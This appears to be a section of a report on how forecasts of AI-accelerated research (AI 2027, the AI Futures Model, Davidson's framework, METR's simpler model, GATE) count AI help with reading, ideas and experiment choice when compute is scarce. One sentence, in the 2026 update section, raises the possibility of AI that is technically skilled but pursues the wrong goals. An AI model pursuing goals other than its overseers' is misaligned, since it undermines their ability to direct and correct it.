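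The list of tasks may change too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues model how firms divide work between people and AI, and find that a small improvement in AI quality can lead firms to suddenly reorganise work, with a large jump in productivity. For example, a laboratory might now search the literature only at the start of a project because each search takes an afternoon. If AI summaries became reliable enough to use without checking, it could search before every experiment. The formula would count this as more of the same reading, even though the searches would now affect decisions they didn't affect before.

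The most important assumption is probably that the tool doesn't change the quality of her work. Jones lists quality control among the tasks whose failure can seriously harm a firm, and a misleading summary can spoil work well beyond the reading. If the researcher loses two weeks a year to one bad summary, that is about 4% of her working year, and the 9% gain from reading three times faster shrinks to about 5%. If the tool instead finds one paper a year that saves her two weeks, the gain grows to about 13%.

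## How do AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model count help with ideas and judgement?

The formula for a researcher's week includes reading as one of her tasks. Two forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, model a whole laboratory instead. In the April 2025 takeoff forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a progress multiplier to each of several milestones. That forecast counts almost no help with ideas until AI can do a researcher's entire job. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) represents research taste separately in its equations.

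### AI 2027's two milestones

The superhuman coder in AI 2027 does coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best programmer, and the company can run 30 such agents for every human researcher on 5% of its compute. Leading human scientists still decide what to study, and they direct large teams of these agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a progress multiplier of 5 at this stage. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole research job, including choosing experiments and interpreting results, and their estimate rises to 25.

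AI 2027 expected AI to master coding first, but was unsure how far behind judgement would be. It gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one. It gave a 55% chance that the coder would lack only the right training environments, and a 30% chance that there would be a deeper scientific problem. In an environment for training judgement, an AI might have to predict an experiment's result before the experiment runs, or pick the most promising breakthroughs of the six months after its training data ends. These environments could be hard to build because the right answers are hard to establish.

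The superhuman coder has some judgement. In the median projection, its research taste is at the 25th percentile of the company's researchers, but the multiplier of 5 leaves out whatever this taste contributes.

### What goes into the 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that writing code becomes about 100 times faster, and then estimate what a laboratory could do differently:

| Effect of very fast coding | Multiplier | How it would work |
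|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | The most important team uses all the chips for a while |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | Teams find ways to test ideas with less compute |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | Agents catch bugs before a run and stop failed runs early |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | One run tests more variables |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | Copies of one AI share the same blind spots |

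The largest effect comes from how teams share chips. If a company today gave its best team all the experiment compute instead of 20%, the team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote code. If code could be written almost instantly, the team could go about five times as fast. Multiplying the ranges gives 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. The two authors settle on 5 and call it a guess.

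None of these effects involves the AI having a better idea. Flexible prioritisation comes closest, but people still have to know which project should get the chips. A literature search that stops a pointless experiment would count as less waste, though the examples of that effect are all engineering. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge the gap and list the coder's help with experiment selection as a reason 5 might be too low. They mention the time people spend thinking and planning only as a bottleneck that might matter sooner than they expect.

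### From 5 to 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the multiplier for a superhuman researcher in three ways. The first extends the list above and adds separate entries for better ideas. Improved taste from having many more AI researchers contributes a factor of 2 to 8, and improved taste from having better ones contributes a factor of 1.5 to 5. Together with the other gains, these produce a multiplier of 417, which both reject as too high.

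The second method builds up the scenario in steps. If everyone at the company worked 30 times faster with the same chips, progress might go 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies that by 3, and making all of them as good as the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. After a deduction for lack of diversity, the estimate is that progress goes 26 times as fast, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

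The third method uses a March 2024 survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, apparently the interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* The interviewers asked how fast overall progress would be with 30 AI copies of each employee, working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double the mean to convert it to algorithmic progress, multiply by the same 2.5 for better researchers, and get 24.

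The figures 26 and 24 both include the factor of 2.5, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. That factor comes from asking eight of the authors' friends who work or used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25. Because a real company already has people of mixed ability, Kokotajlo and Lifland take the square root, 2.5, as the gain from raising everyone to the top.

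The same survey found a factor of 3.25 for experiment selection alone, and the square root of that is 1.8. By this estimate, a laboratory would work about 1.8 times as fast if everyone chose experiments as well as its best researcher. This is a large effect, but to achieve it with AI, the AI's advice would have to be as good as the best researcher's, and researchers would have to follow it.

The five interviewees' answers also show how easily combining gains can overstate the total. Their separate estimates for better debugging, better prioritisation and other changes multiplied to about 14, almost three times their direct answer of 5. Adding a line for reading to AI 2027's list could make the total less accurate if the other lines already include part of that benefit.

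### The years before the superhuman coder

The forecast needed a starting point because AI was already helping researchers before either milestone. In late 2024, Lifland and his colleagues asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much faster their whole company was progressing than it would with no AI models from after 2022. Their estimates of this progress multiplier ranged from 1.1 to 1.2, with a median of 1.15. Lifland's own best guess was about 1.1. Four people is a tiny sample, but they were estimating the quantity the forecast needed, rather than how much faster they felt they worked individually.

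AI 2027's model then fills in the years between by exponential interpolation. Progress towards the superhuman coder is measured in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If f is the fraction of the distance covered, on a scale where each tenfold increase counts the same, then

progress multiplier = 1.1 × (5 / 1.1)^f

The multiplier is 1.6 a quarter of the way there, 2.3 halfway and 3.4 at three quarters. Starting at 1.05 or 1.2 changes the halfway figure by about 0.1 at most. The shape of the curve matters far more, but the survey provides no evidence about it.

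The four researchers may have included help with reading and ideas in their estimates of 1.1 to 1.2, but the 5 at the other end of this curve excludes it. If AI became much better at suggesting experiments in 2026, the forecast would therefore not change unless someone raised one of the end points by hand.

### titotal's criticism

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of AI 2027's timelines model, which forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. titotal argued that the model had very little empirical support. The model allowed the length of coding tasks that AI can do to grow faster than exponentially, but titotal argued that the data didn't support this and that the particular curve was arbitrary. titotal also complained that the authors had replaced a fitted benchmark curve with their own judgement, and criticised how the model handled speed-ups before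 coding is fully automated.

Kokotajlo and Lifland conceded several mistakes, including a widely shared graph that didn't represent a typical run of the model, and paid titotal $500. They defended using judgement where data are missing, and argued that a flawed model is still worth publishing if nobody has a better one. They thought superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility despite the critique. Lifland later said he had tried not to tune the parameters to fit his existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent.

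They replied briefly that they had not looked into the critique of the early speed-ups in depth, and that the effect of automation in the model seemed intuitively reasonable to them. When they rebuilt the model later that year, these speed-ups were the largest single reason for its later dates.

### The AI Futures Model, equation by equation

The new model still begins with coding. As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks, following an S-shaped curve. On each task, the model adds up human and AI labour. AI contributes nothing until effective compute reaches the level that the task requires, and then becomes steadily more efficient at it. A CES function combines the tasks:

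coding labour = [average over tasks of (human labour + AI labour)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A ρ of −2 gives a σ of 0.33, so the coding tasks that AI can't do limit the gains from automating the rest quite strongly.

Adding programmers also has diminishing returns, because they must divide up the work and coordinate. The model takes the square root:

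serial coding labour = (coding labour)^0.5

Four times as many programmers are therefore worth as much as making the existing ones twice as fast. The next step combines this labour with chips to give experiment throughput:

experiment throughput = [α · (experiment compute^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) · (serial coding labour)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

Here α sets the relative weight of compute and labour, and the exponent of 0.65 means that doubling the compute increases its contribution by only 57%. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 0.87. This is close to 1, the value in a Cobb-Douglas function, which Kwa describes as similar to the project's assumption. But because σ is below 1, throughput has a ceiling even with unlimited coding labour. The authors are extremely unsure where that ceiling is, and their 90% interval for the speedup in research from infinite coding labour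 runs from 2 to 201 times.

Research taste then multiplies the result:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = research effort / (algorithmic efficiency)^β

The exponent β describes how much harder further improvements become as methods get better. Of the quantities AI can improve in this model, taste affects progress most directly. It is outside the CES function, so a shortage of chips doesn't limit its effect. Doubling a laboratory's taste doubles its research effort, whereas doubling its number of programmers raises throughput by less than 41%.

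### AI with below-average taste

The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.70. Between them, taste is lognormally distributed, and each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.5. A survey of twelve people partly supported this shape within the human range. AI's taste rises along the same scale with effective compute, starting from a guess at its level when the Automated Coder arrives.

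In this model, an AI whose taste is worse than most researchers' can still help, but only by replacing researchers whose taste is even worse. The laboratory's taste is the average across everyone after these replacements. The table applies the parameters above and assumes that the AI replaces every researcher with lower taste.

| AI's taste compared with the laboratory's researchers | Laboratory's average taste, compared with no AI |
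|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.01 times |
| 25th percentile | 1.04 times |
| 50th percentile | 1.12 times |
| 90th percentile | 1.61 times |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.4 times |

An AI at the 25th percentile of researchers, where AI 2027 placed its superhuman coder, adds about 4% to research effort. An AI as good as the median researcher adds 12%. Most of the benefit comes after AI is better than most of the researchers it works with.

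This rule is probably too pessimistic about AI as an adviser. A good researcher can get a useful suggestion from a system whose judgement is worse than hers, as she can from a graduate student, because she can ignore the bad suggestions. She may also know her own area well but miss a relevant result from another field that the system could point out. Lifland has acknowledged that the model doesn't really represent how human and AI taste complement each other. This is a serious omission for partial automation, where people still make the decisions.

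The average also gives too little weight to the few senior researchers who choose directions for everyone else, since their taste should count for more than their share of the staff. Lifland agreed with this objection too, and said the team had intended to replace the average but hadn't got to it in time. With that change, a tool that helped only those few people choose better would count for more, and replacing the weakest researchers would count for even less.

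### Where reading would enter

None of these equations has a term for reading or synthesis. Experiment throughput depends only on coding labour and experiment compute. The AI Futures Project defines research taste broadly, to include setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Reading presumably contributes to all three, but in the equations taste improves only through AI that is better than some of the staff.

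The reading tool from earlier can still have a small effect through coding. It saves the researcher 2 hours 40 minutes a week. If she used to code for 20 hours and spends all the saved time on more code, her coding labour rises by 13%. If we treat this in the model like 13% more programmers, serial coding labour rises by about 6% and experiment throughput by less. If she instead uses the time to think harder about what to try next, nothing in the model changes.

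A model by Lifland from early 2024 came closer to counting such help. It represented a research team's experiments by adding up the time taken by the work before each run, the run itself and the analysis afterwards. AI could speed up every part except the run, so faster thinking would have directly shortened the time each experiment took. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered the approach promising but didn't find time to develop it.

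The authors model coding in detail because it takes up more labour and has better data, not because they consider thinking unimportant. They allow their superhuman researcher only 1% of the company's compute for research taste and the Automated Coder 5%, on the grounds that people currently spend more labour on coding than on generating and selecting ideas. Kokotajlo admits that the link between coding ability and taste is a guess. He would prefer to predict AI's taste from measured coding uplift, since he expects taste to improve noticeably by the time agents make coding 10 or 100 times faster.

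### Why the early speed-ups shrank

With Lifland's median parameters, AI 2027's model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

- About two years come from smaller effects of AI research automation before the superhuman coder.
- About one year comes from new parameter estimates, mostly about how quickly AI handles longer coding tasks.
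- About one year comes from slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff.
- About one year comes from including experiment compute, which the old model ignored when calculating algorithmic progress.

The first change is that the new model accounts for improvements becoming harder to find. AI 2027's timelines model implicitly assumed they never do, so if AI made research twice as productive, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the help lasted. In the new model, the growth rate also doubles at first, but then falls back as the easier improvements run out.

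The other part is the curve between the present and the superhuman coder. A bug in the old model's interpolation explains about half of the difference in early speed-ups. The rest comes from the old model's choice of curve, which was more optimistic than the one the new equations produce. In those equations, unautomated coding tasks, limited compute and mediocre AI taste all keep the early multiplier low.

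The revision came mainly from better modelling of research automation, which the authors say changed their views more than new empirical evidence did. It did not rest on a finding that AI was less useful to researchers than the 2024 survey suggested. The later date is therefore less certain than the five-year difference might imply, because another plausible way of counting early help could move it again. For example, counting advice from AI with middling research taste would raise the early speed-ups somewhat.

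### What changed in 2026

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a deliberately conservative alternative to the AI Futures Model, which it describes as driven by full coding automation and superhuman research taste. Meanwhile, the AI Futures Model's authors were becoming uneasy about how much it depended on METR's time horizon. Nobody knew how long a task an AI would have to complete before a company could do without human programmers.

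In the summer of 2026 they added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They gave coding uplift the most weight. A simple version assumes that the extra speed AI provides (coding uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

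This curve stays low for longer than AI 2027's. With AI 2027's end points of 1.1 and 5, the new rule would give 1.6 at the halfway point instead of 2.3. This compares only the curves' shapes, since one rule covers coding and the other covers all algorithmic progress. But it shows how much the choice of curve affects estimates for the period when AI helps without taking over. The AI Futures Model also lowers the estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when AI 2027 begins.

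Another correction went the other way. The earlier code treated the current rate of progress as roughly what people would achieve without AI. By 2026 the authors considered AI's contribution too large to ignore, so they separated it out. Otherwise the model would have counted some of AI's help twice, first as ordinary human progress and then as AI's contribution, and its forecasts would have been too early.

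The estimates for research taste changed less. After seeing preliminary results from an unpublished evaluation of AI's taste, Lifland raised his estimate of a top researcher's advantage over a median one from 3.7 to 4, and his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves by about a tenth. The date of the Automated Coder still depends on coding uplift, revenue and time horizons, not on measurements of taste. Better AI reading would affect that date only indirectly, by making research more productive or by showing up in a survey about coding.

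Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update, suggested that "epistemics and alignment" might become the bottleneck, because AI could be technically skilled but still reason badly or pursue the wrong goals. If sound reasoning complements technical skill and improves more slowly, coding uplift would also grow more slowly. AI would then need better judgement even to finish automating coding, well before it could choose experiments better than the laboratory's best researchers.

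## How do models built on the share of tasks automated count it?

The AI Futures Model treats coding and research taste separately. Other models use a single number for the whole job, the fraction of tasks that AI has taken over. In these models, help with reading and ideas counts only if it raises that fraction. Whether it does depends largely on how the model defines a task and how much of a task AI must do for it to count as automated.

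### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI the work requires.

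He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. The full *Takeoff speeds report* defines this as the pay that people earn while doing them:

weight of a task = pay for the time spent on the task / pay for the time spent on all tasks

For one researcher on a fixed salary, a task's weight is its share of the researcher's time. Across a laboratory, an hour of reading by a research director counts for more than an hour of reading by a new engineer, because the director earns more. But an afternoon the director spends choosing a direction for the whole team has the same weight as an afternoon of routine meetings.

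In Davidson's model, the fraction of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute. His best guess is that a training run equivalent to 10^32 arithmetic operations with 2020's algorithms would produce AI that can do 20% of tasks, and that 10^36 would be enough for all of them. The gap is a factor of 10^4, though he considers anything from 10 to 10^8 plausible. He assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so AI might already do 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of tasks in the economy.

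CES functions then combine the work of people and AI. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, lists one function for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Leaving aside equipment and experiment compute, which can limit the gains, automating a fraction x of research tasks multiplies research work by

at least 1/(1 − x), and at most 1/(1 − x)^3

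Automating 20% of tasks multiplies research work by between 1.25 and 1.95, and automating half of them multiplies it by between 2 and 8. The lower figure in each range comes from people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI takes over half of the tasks, people can put twice as much work into each of the others, and if AI also doubles the work done on its own tasks, output doubles. The higher figure applies when AI does an unlimited amount of work on its tasks, and its exponent of 3 follows from Davidson's best guess for σ, about 0.67. These are immediate gains, and they shrink as the easier discoveries run out.

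Partial automation makes a large difference to his forecasts. With his best-guess parameters, automation takes about 12 years to go from 20% to 100% of the economy's tasks if AI contributes nothing to its own development, and about 5 years if it does. Across 10,000 simulations with varying parameters, the median time is 2.9 years for the economy's tasks and 4.3 years for research tasks. Research probably takes longer because it reaches 20% earlier, when AI is still giving researchers little help.

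### What happens to a reading assistant

A task in this framework is either automated or not. The *Takeoff speeds report* avoids partly automated tasks by dividing work into its smallest subtasks. For instance, preparing a presentation includes learning about the topic, which includes searching for relevant articles and extracting information from them.

Suppose the researcher's 4 hours of weekly reading consist of 1 hour of searching, 1 hour 40 minutes of extracting information and 1 hour 20 minutes of working out what the findings mean together. A search agent that completely takes over the searching and extracting would leave her with 1 hour 20 minutes of reading. An assistant that makes all three steps three times faster, while she stays involved in each, would leave her with the same amount. Both save 2 hours 40 minutes of a 40-hour week, but the agent has automated 6.7% of her tasks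 and the assistant has automated none.

An obvious correction is to count the time saved as automated work:

fraction automated = time share × (1 − 1/task speed-up) = 0.1 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.067

This gives an uplift of 1.07 with Davidson's lower formula, the same as Amdahl's law, and 1.23 with his higher formula. The higher figure is too large, because at his value of σ the earlier formula for a researcher's week gives 1.10 for reading that is three times faster. The difference arises because the search agent can do a thousand times as much searching without using any of her time, whereas reading with the assistant still takes some of her time for every paper. To get 1.10 from the higher formula, a modeller would have to enter 3.1% instead of 6.7%. So no single conversion from assistance to automation works in every case, even when the speed-up and the time share are both known.

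The same report defines another quantity that would treat the two tools equally. It measures how much more people produce with AI than they would alone, expressed as the number of extra remote workers who would add the same value. This is close to the parallel form of researcher uplift. But the Full Takeoff Model has to calculate the quantity from the tasks that AI has taken over, so it would still leave out help that only makes people faster.

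Fixing the weights at their 2020 values can also undercount work that becomes useful once AI makes it cheap. For example, almost nobody was paid in 2020 to summarise two hundred papers before a small experiment, so that work has practically no weight. Davidson acknowledges that the set of tasks isn't really fixed and that AI will help create new ones.

The framework also doesn't record which tasks AI takes over first. The full report does discuss what makes a task easier for AI, such as having to remember a lot of information, needing constant attention, or having answers that are easier to check than to produce. Searching and extracting fit the first two well. Deciding which finding should change a laboratory's plans fits none of the three especially well, so AI would probably take it over later.

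The *Takeoff speeds report* also considers whether AI could be quite capable and still have little effect because partly automating a job is awkward. In its example, every job requires 90 of 100 basic tasks, and a company can't fit AI into a job until it can do 80 of those 90. AI has almost no effect for a long time, then partly automates most jobs shortly before it automates them completely. Reading looks like an exception, since a researcher can give a paper to a chatbot and use the summary without reorganising the rest of her work. Help with reading could therefore arrive well before most other automation, though with a weight of a few per cent it would add little by itself.

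### METR's model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model for METR keeps the idea of a single fraction but has only 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It has two main equations:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ / S^β

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C · S))^v)

S is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and extra compute help, and β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. A higher v makes f rise faster as effective compute grows.

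The term L / (1 − f) is the same as Davidson's lower formula. Kwa assumes that people work only on tasks AI can't do, that the tasks AI can do are never a bottleneck, and that σ between tasks is 0. In the model, better algorithms raise effective compute, which raises f, which speeds up the search for better algorithms.

When AI can do 99% of the tasks, people can put 100 times as much work into each remaining one. With α at about 0.21, from the middle of Kwa's parameter ranges, this would at first make algorithmic progress only about 2.6 times as fast (100^0.21) if compute stayed the same. In his simulations compute also grows, and this contributes more to research output than the growth in labour does.

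The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. That date is most sensitive to β and v, but a pessimistic value for only one of them doesn't push it beyond 2036. In most runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. The model took about 15 hours to build and write up, and Kwa calls its parameters educated guesses. He would like to test the model against the past but doubts this is feasible, because AI did so little of the work before 2025.

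Kwa leaves out research taste as a separate skill. He regards early taste as continuous with the planning that coding already involves, and ignores the superhuman taste that might come later. He therefore uses the model to predict when AI will automate AI research, not how fast progress would be afterwards. Early on, the simplification is reasonable for decisions about how to build an experiment, where planning and coding overlap, but less so for decisions about which of five experiments to run on the available chips.

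Help with reading can still enter the model through its starting point. Kwa assumes that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of between 1.33 and 2. One of his suggestions for improving this estimate is to ask laboratory staff about their uplift and convert the answer:

f = 1 − 1/uplift

If the staff include the time they save on reading, the model counts it, even if AI has not fully automated any task. By this conversion, the assistant that triples reading speed is worth 6.7%, the same as the search agent. But Kwa also suggests estimating f from transcripts of coding agents, which would leave out most help with reading.

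Suppose AI already does 40% of the work and better reading tools raise this to 46.7%. People can then put 12.5% more work into each remaining task, and with an α of 0.21, algorithmic progress becomes about 2.5% faster. But after the starting date, f depends only on effective compute. If a laboratory gave its researchers an excellent literature tool in 2027, the forecast would not change unless someone adjusted the parameters.

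### Is uplift easier to measure than time horizons?

Kwa built his model around uplift partly because he distrusts the AI Futures Model's reliance on time horizons. Changing a single parameter for how the horizon grows can move that model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland doubts that using uplift would narrow the range much, because there is very little evidence about how large uplift is now and even less about its trend. He also finds it implausible that Kwa's model assigns such a high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agrees that he is less certain overall than the model's output suggests.

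Kwa replied that even rough figures are evidence against very late dates. If uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026, AI was doing 37.5% of the work. If AI was doing at most 20% a year earlier, its share must be rising steeply, and if it continued along that curve, automation would be nearly complete well before 2049.

The calculation works because f follows an S-curve, which means that f / (1 − f) grows exponentially when effective compute does. In this model, that ratio equals uplift minus 1. Kwa's figures imply that it grew from 0.25 to 0.6 in a year, a factor of 2.4. If effective compute kept growing at the same rate, the ratio would take another 5.8 years, until late 2031, to reach 99, which corresponds to 99% automation.

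The 1.6 figure came from the AI Futures Project's website, and Lifland replied that it should have been 1.8. With that correction, uplift minus 1 grew by a factor of 3.2 in the year, and 99% automation would come after 4.1 years, in early 2030. This small change in a guess about present uplift moves the date by more than a year and a half, which supports Lifland's doubts about precision. But Kwa is probably right that such figures make dates in the late 2040s less likely, provided the curve keeps its shape. Kwa and Lifland agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better basis by the end of 2026, and the AI Futures Model's summer update gave coding uplift the most weight.

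### Models in which the help disappears

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. AI can then do more of the economy's tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. As in Davidson's framework, the fraction of tasks automated rises with effective compute until there is enough to automate them all.

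Research itself depends on money:

growth rate of S = θ · I^λ / S^φ

S is again algorithmic efficiency, and I is spending on software research. θ sets how effective that spending is, λ sets how much extra spending helps, and φ sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. Epoch AI chose total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. It suggests lowering λ to represent bottlenecks from human researchers.

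If a reading tool made every AI researcher 7% more productive at no extra cost, research in *GATE* would not speed up. The tool could matter only indirectly, if AI also made the economy larger and some of the extra income went into research. A user could include the tool's direct effect by raising θ, but would need another model to work out by how much. This simplification is sensible for studying economic growth, but it makes *GATE* nearly useless for judging a particular kind of help to researchers. *GATE* also has a fixed list of tasks, so it can't represent new kinds of reading that only AI makes worthwhile.

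Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts its analysis at full automation, when AI can replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. It examines whether software progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of hardware. The introduction mentions that AI already helps researchers write code and analyse papers, but the analysis goes directly from human researchers to their complete replacement. Better reading tools might bring the starting date forward, but the model doesn't predict that date or count any help before it.

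The models covered so far compare as follows:

| Model | What AI automates | Are reading and ideas separate from coding? | Does partial help count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's takeoff forecast | All coding, then the whole research job | Ideas are, as part of experiment selection; reading isn't | Only through an assumed curve between milestones |
| AI Futures Model | Individual coding tasks, with research taste on its own scale | Taste is; reading isn't | Yes for coding; for taste, only when AI is better than some of the staff |
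| Davidson | The smallest subtasks, weighted by pay | No | Yes if AI takes over whole subtasks; no if it only speeds people up |
| METR's simpler model | A fraction of all AI research tasks | No | Yes, if the estimate of starting uplift includes it |
| *GATE* | A fraction of the economy's tasks | No, because research depends on spending | Not directly |
| Forethought | All AI research at once | No | No |

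### Should reading have its own term?

Kwa argues that detailed models can be more accurate but are harder to understand, more sensitive to their assumptions and more likely to fit noise. Modelling research taste as the AI Futures Model does would require about six more parameters. Modelling reading would require at least a time share, a speed-up and a value of σ, all uncertain. An overall estimate of uplift needs none of these. A tool that adds 7% to researchers' output also makes little difference to predictions of when AI will do nearly all AI research.

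But using a single fraction assumes that AI progresses through the whole job along one curve. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time, and AI gradually takes over all of it while making no progress on anything else. The fraction would rise to 50% and stop, and with no substitution between tasks, uplift would never exceed 2. Yet an S-curve fitted to the rise from 20% to 37.5% could predict 99% a few years later. Kwa's range of 25% to 50% for January 2026 fits both this case and his own forecast. Only separate evidence about reading, ideas and judgement could show whether AI was progressing on those tasks too.

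A single fraction also represents better decisions poorly. A literature search that rules out a pointless experiment saves all the time needed to implement that experiment, even though AI has not taken over any of the implementation.

Using two fractions, one for engineering and one for research cognition, would solve the first problem without adding many parameters. Suppose engineering takes 70% of researchers' time and cognition 30%. If AI does 90% of the engineering and 20% of the cognition, people still have to do 31% of the original work, and uplift is about 3.2. Raising AI's share of cognition to 40% would reduce the remaining work to 25% and increase uplift to 4. A model with a single fraction would show only a rise from 69% to 75%, without showing which kind of work had changed. A model with two fractions would still not count better decisions.

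## Do faster reading and better ideas help when compute for experiments is scarce?

Suppose a laboratory already uses all of its chips, and its researchers get a better tool for reading and developing ideas. The tool might save them time, give them more ideas to test, or help them choose better ideas. When chips are scarce, saved time loses almost half of its value, and extra ideas can lose all of theirs. Help with choosing ideas keeps its full value because the laboratory gets more out of the same chips.

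### Saved time

The exponent that Redwood Research applies to researcher uplift is part of a rule of thumb by Ryan Greenblatt. The full rule is

algorithmic progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of its starting level. Greenblatt expects the rule to hold roughly for increases of less than thirtyfold. The rule describes the immediate change in speed, before improvements become harder to find.

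The tool that makes reading three times faster has a researcher uplift of 1.09. With the same chips, the rule gives algorithmic progress that is 1.09^0.55, or about 1.05, times as fast. Greenblatt's alternative exponents for labour, 0.3 and 0.7, give 1.03 and 1.06. Even instant reading, which has a maximum uplift of 1.23, would make algorithmic progress only 12% faster.

The reading tool's gain is small compared with what new chips add. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. At that rate, compute growth takes about five weeks to add as much as the reading tool does.

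Greenblatt's exponents are judgements, and spending data suggest a lower exponent for labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, set compute's exponent equal to its share of research spending at leading laboratories. They guess that this share is 59% to 75% and use two thirds as their central value. With that value, labour's exponent is one third and the reading tool speeds up progress by only 3%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also assumes its exponent for compute, one half, which is close to Greenblatt's.

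### More ideas

A hypothetical laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, and 10 of them succeed. It already has 200 ideas to choose from, and a new tool adds another 200 of similar quality. The laboratory can still run only 100 experiments, so if it picks ideas no better than chance, about 10 will still succeed.

A longer list does help if researchers can partly tell good ideas from bad ones before testing them. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, and the laboratory tests the ideas it rates highest, then

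average quality of tested ideas = average quality of all ideas + r · i · s

Here r is the correlation between the laboratory's ratings and the ideas' true quality, and s is the standard deviation of that quality. The factor i rises as the laboratory tests a smaller share of its ideas, from 0.80 when it tests half to 1.27 when it tests a quarter and 1.75 when it tests a tenth. The table shows how many standard deviations the tested ideas are above the average idea.

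| Ideas competing for 100 experiments | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.88 |

With 200 ideas, raising r from 0.2 to 0.32 helps as much as doubling the list, without anyone having to assess 200 more proposals. The gain from a longer list also shrinks if the tool's ideas are worse on average than the researchers' own. An ideation tool would help most in a group with spare chips and few ideas, and less at a leading company whose teams compete for compute.

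### Better choices

If better reading and choice of experiments raise the number of successes from 10 to 12 a month, while the laboratory still runs 100 experiments, algorithmic progress becomes 20% faster, assuming all successes are equally valuable. Greenblatt's exponent doesn't reduce this gain, because the laboratory gets more from each experiment without adding labour or compute. The AI Futures Model also treats research taste as a multiplier on the output of experiments.

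Under Greenblatt's rule, the laboratory would need a researcher uplift of 1.39, or 50% more experiment compute, to get the same 20% gain. If a reading tool's uplift from speed alone is capped at 1.23, it could not reach 1.39 that way. Better choices of experiments would produce the same gain if just two more in every hundred succeeded. Whether AI can choose experiments that well needs to be tested.

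Successes also differ in value. If one of the 10 accounts for half of the month's progress and the other nine contribute equally, two more like those nine add only 11%. A tool that steered researchers towards safe, minor improvements could raise the number of successes while slowing progress, if the laboratory dropped a few ambitious experiments to make room for them.

A laboratory that runs 100 experiments a month might not notice if a tool raised its success rate from 10% to 12%, because the number of successes would typically vary by about 3 from month to month by chance alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a conventional statistical test, the laboratory would need about 3,800 experiments with the tool and 3,800 without it. Each set would take more than three years. Staff would probably have to judge the tool by individual decisions, such as whether it stopped an experiment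 that someone else had already shown to be pointless.

### How much compute goes to experiments?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The totals are uncertain because they come from September 2024 investor documents that include projections for the end of the year. Epoch AI also had to estimate the size of most training runs.

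Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies smaller than OpenAI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, they estimate from stock-market filings that final training runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

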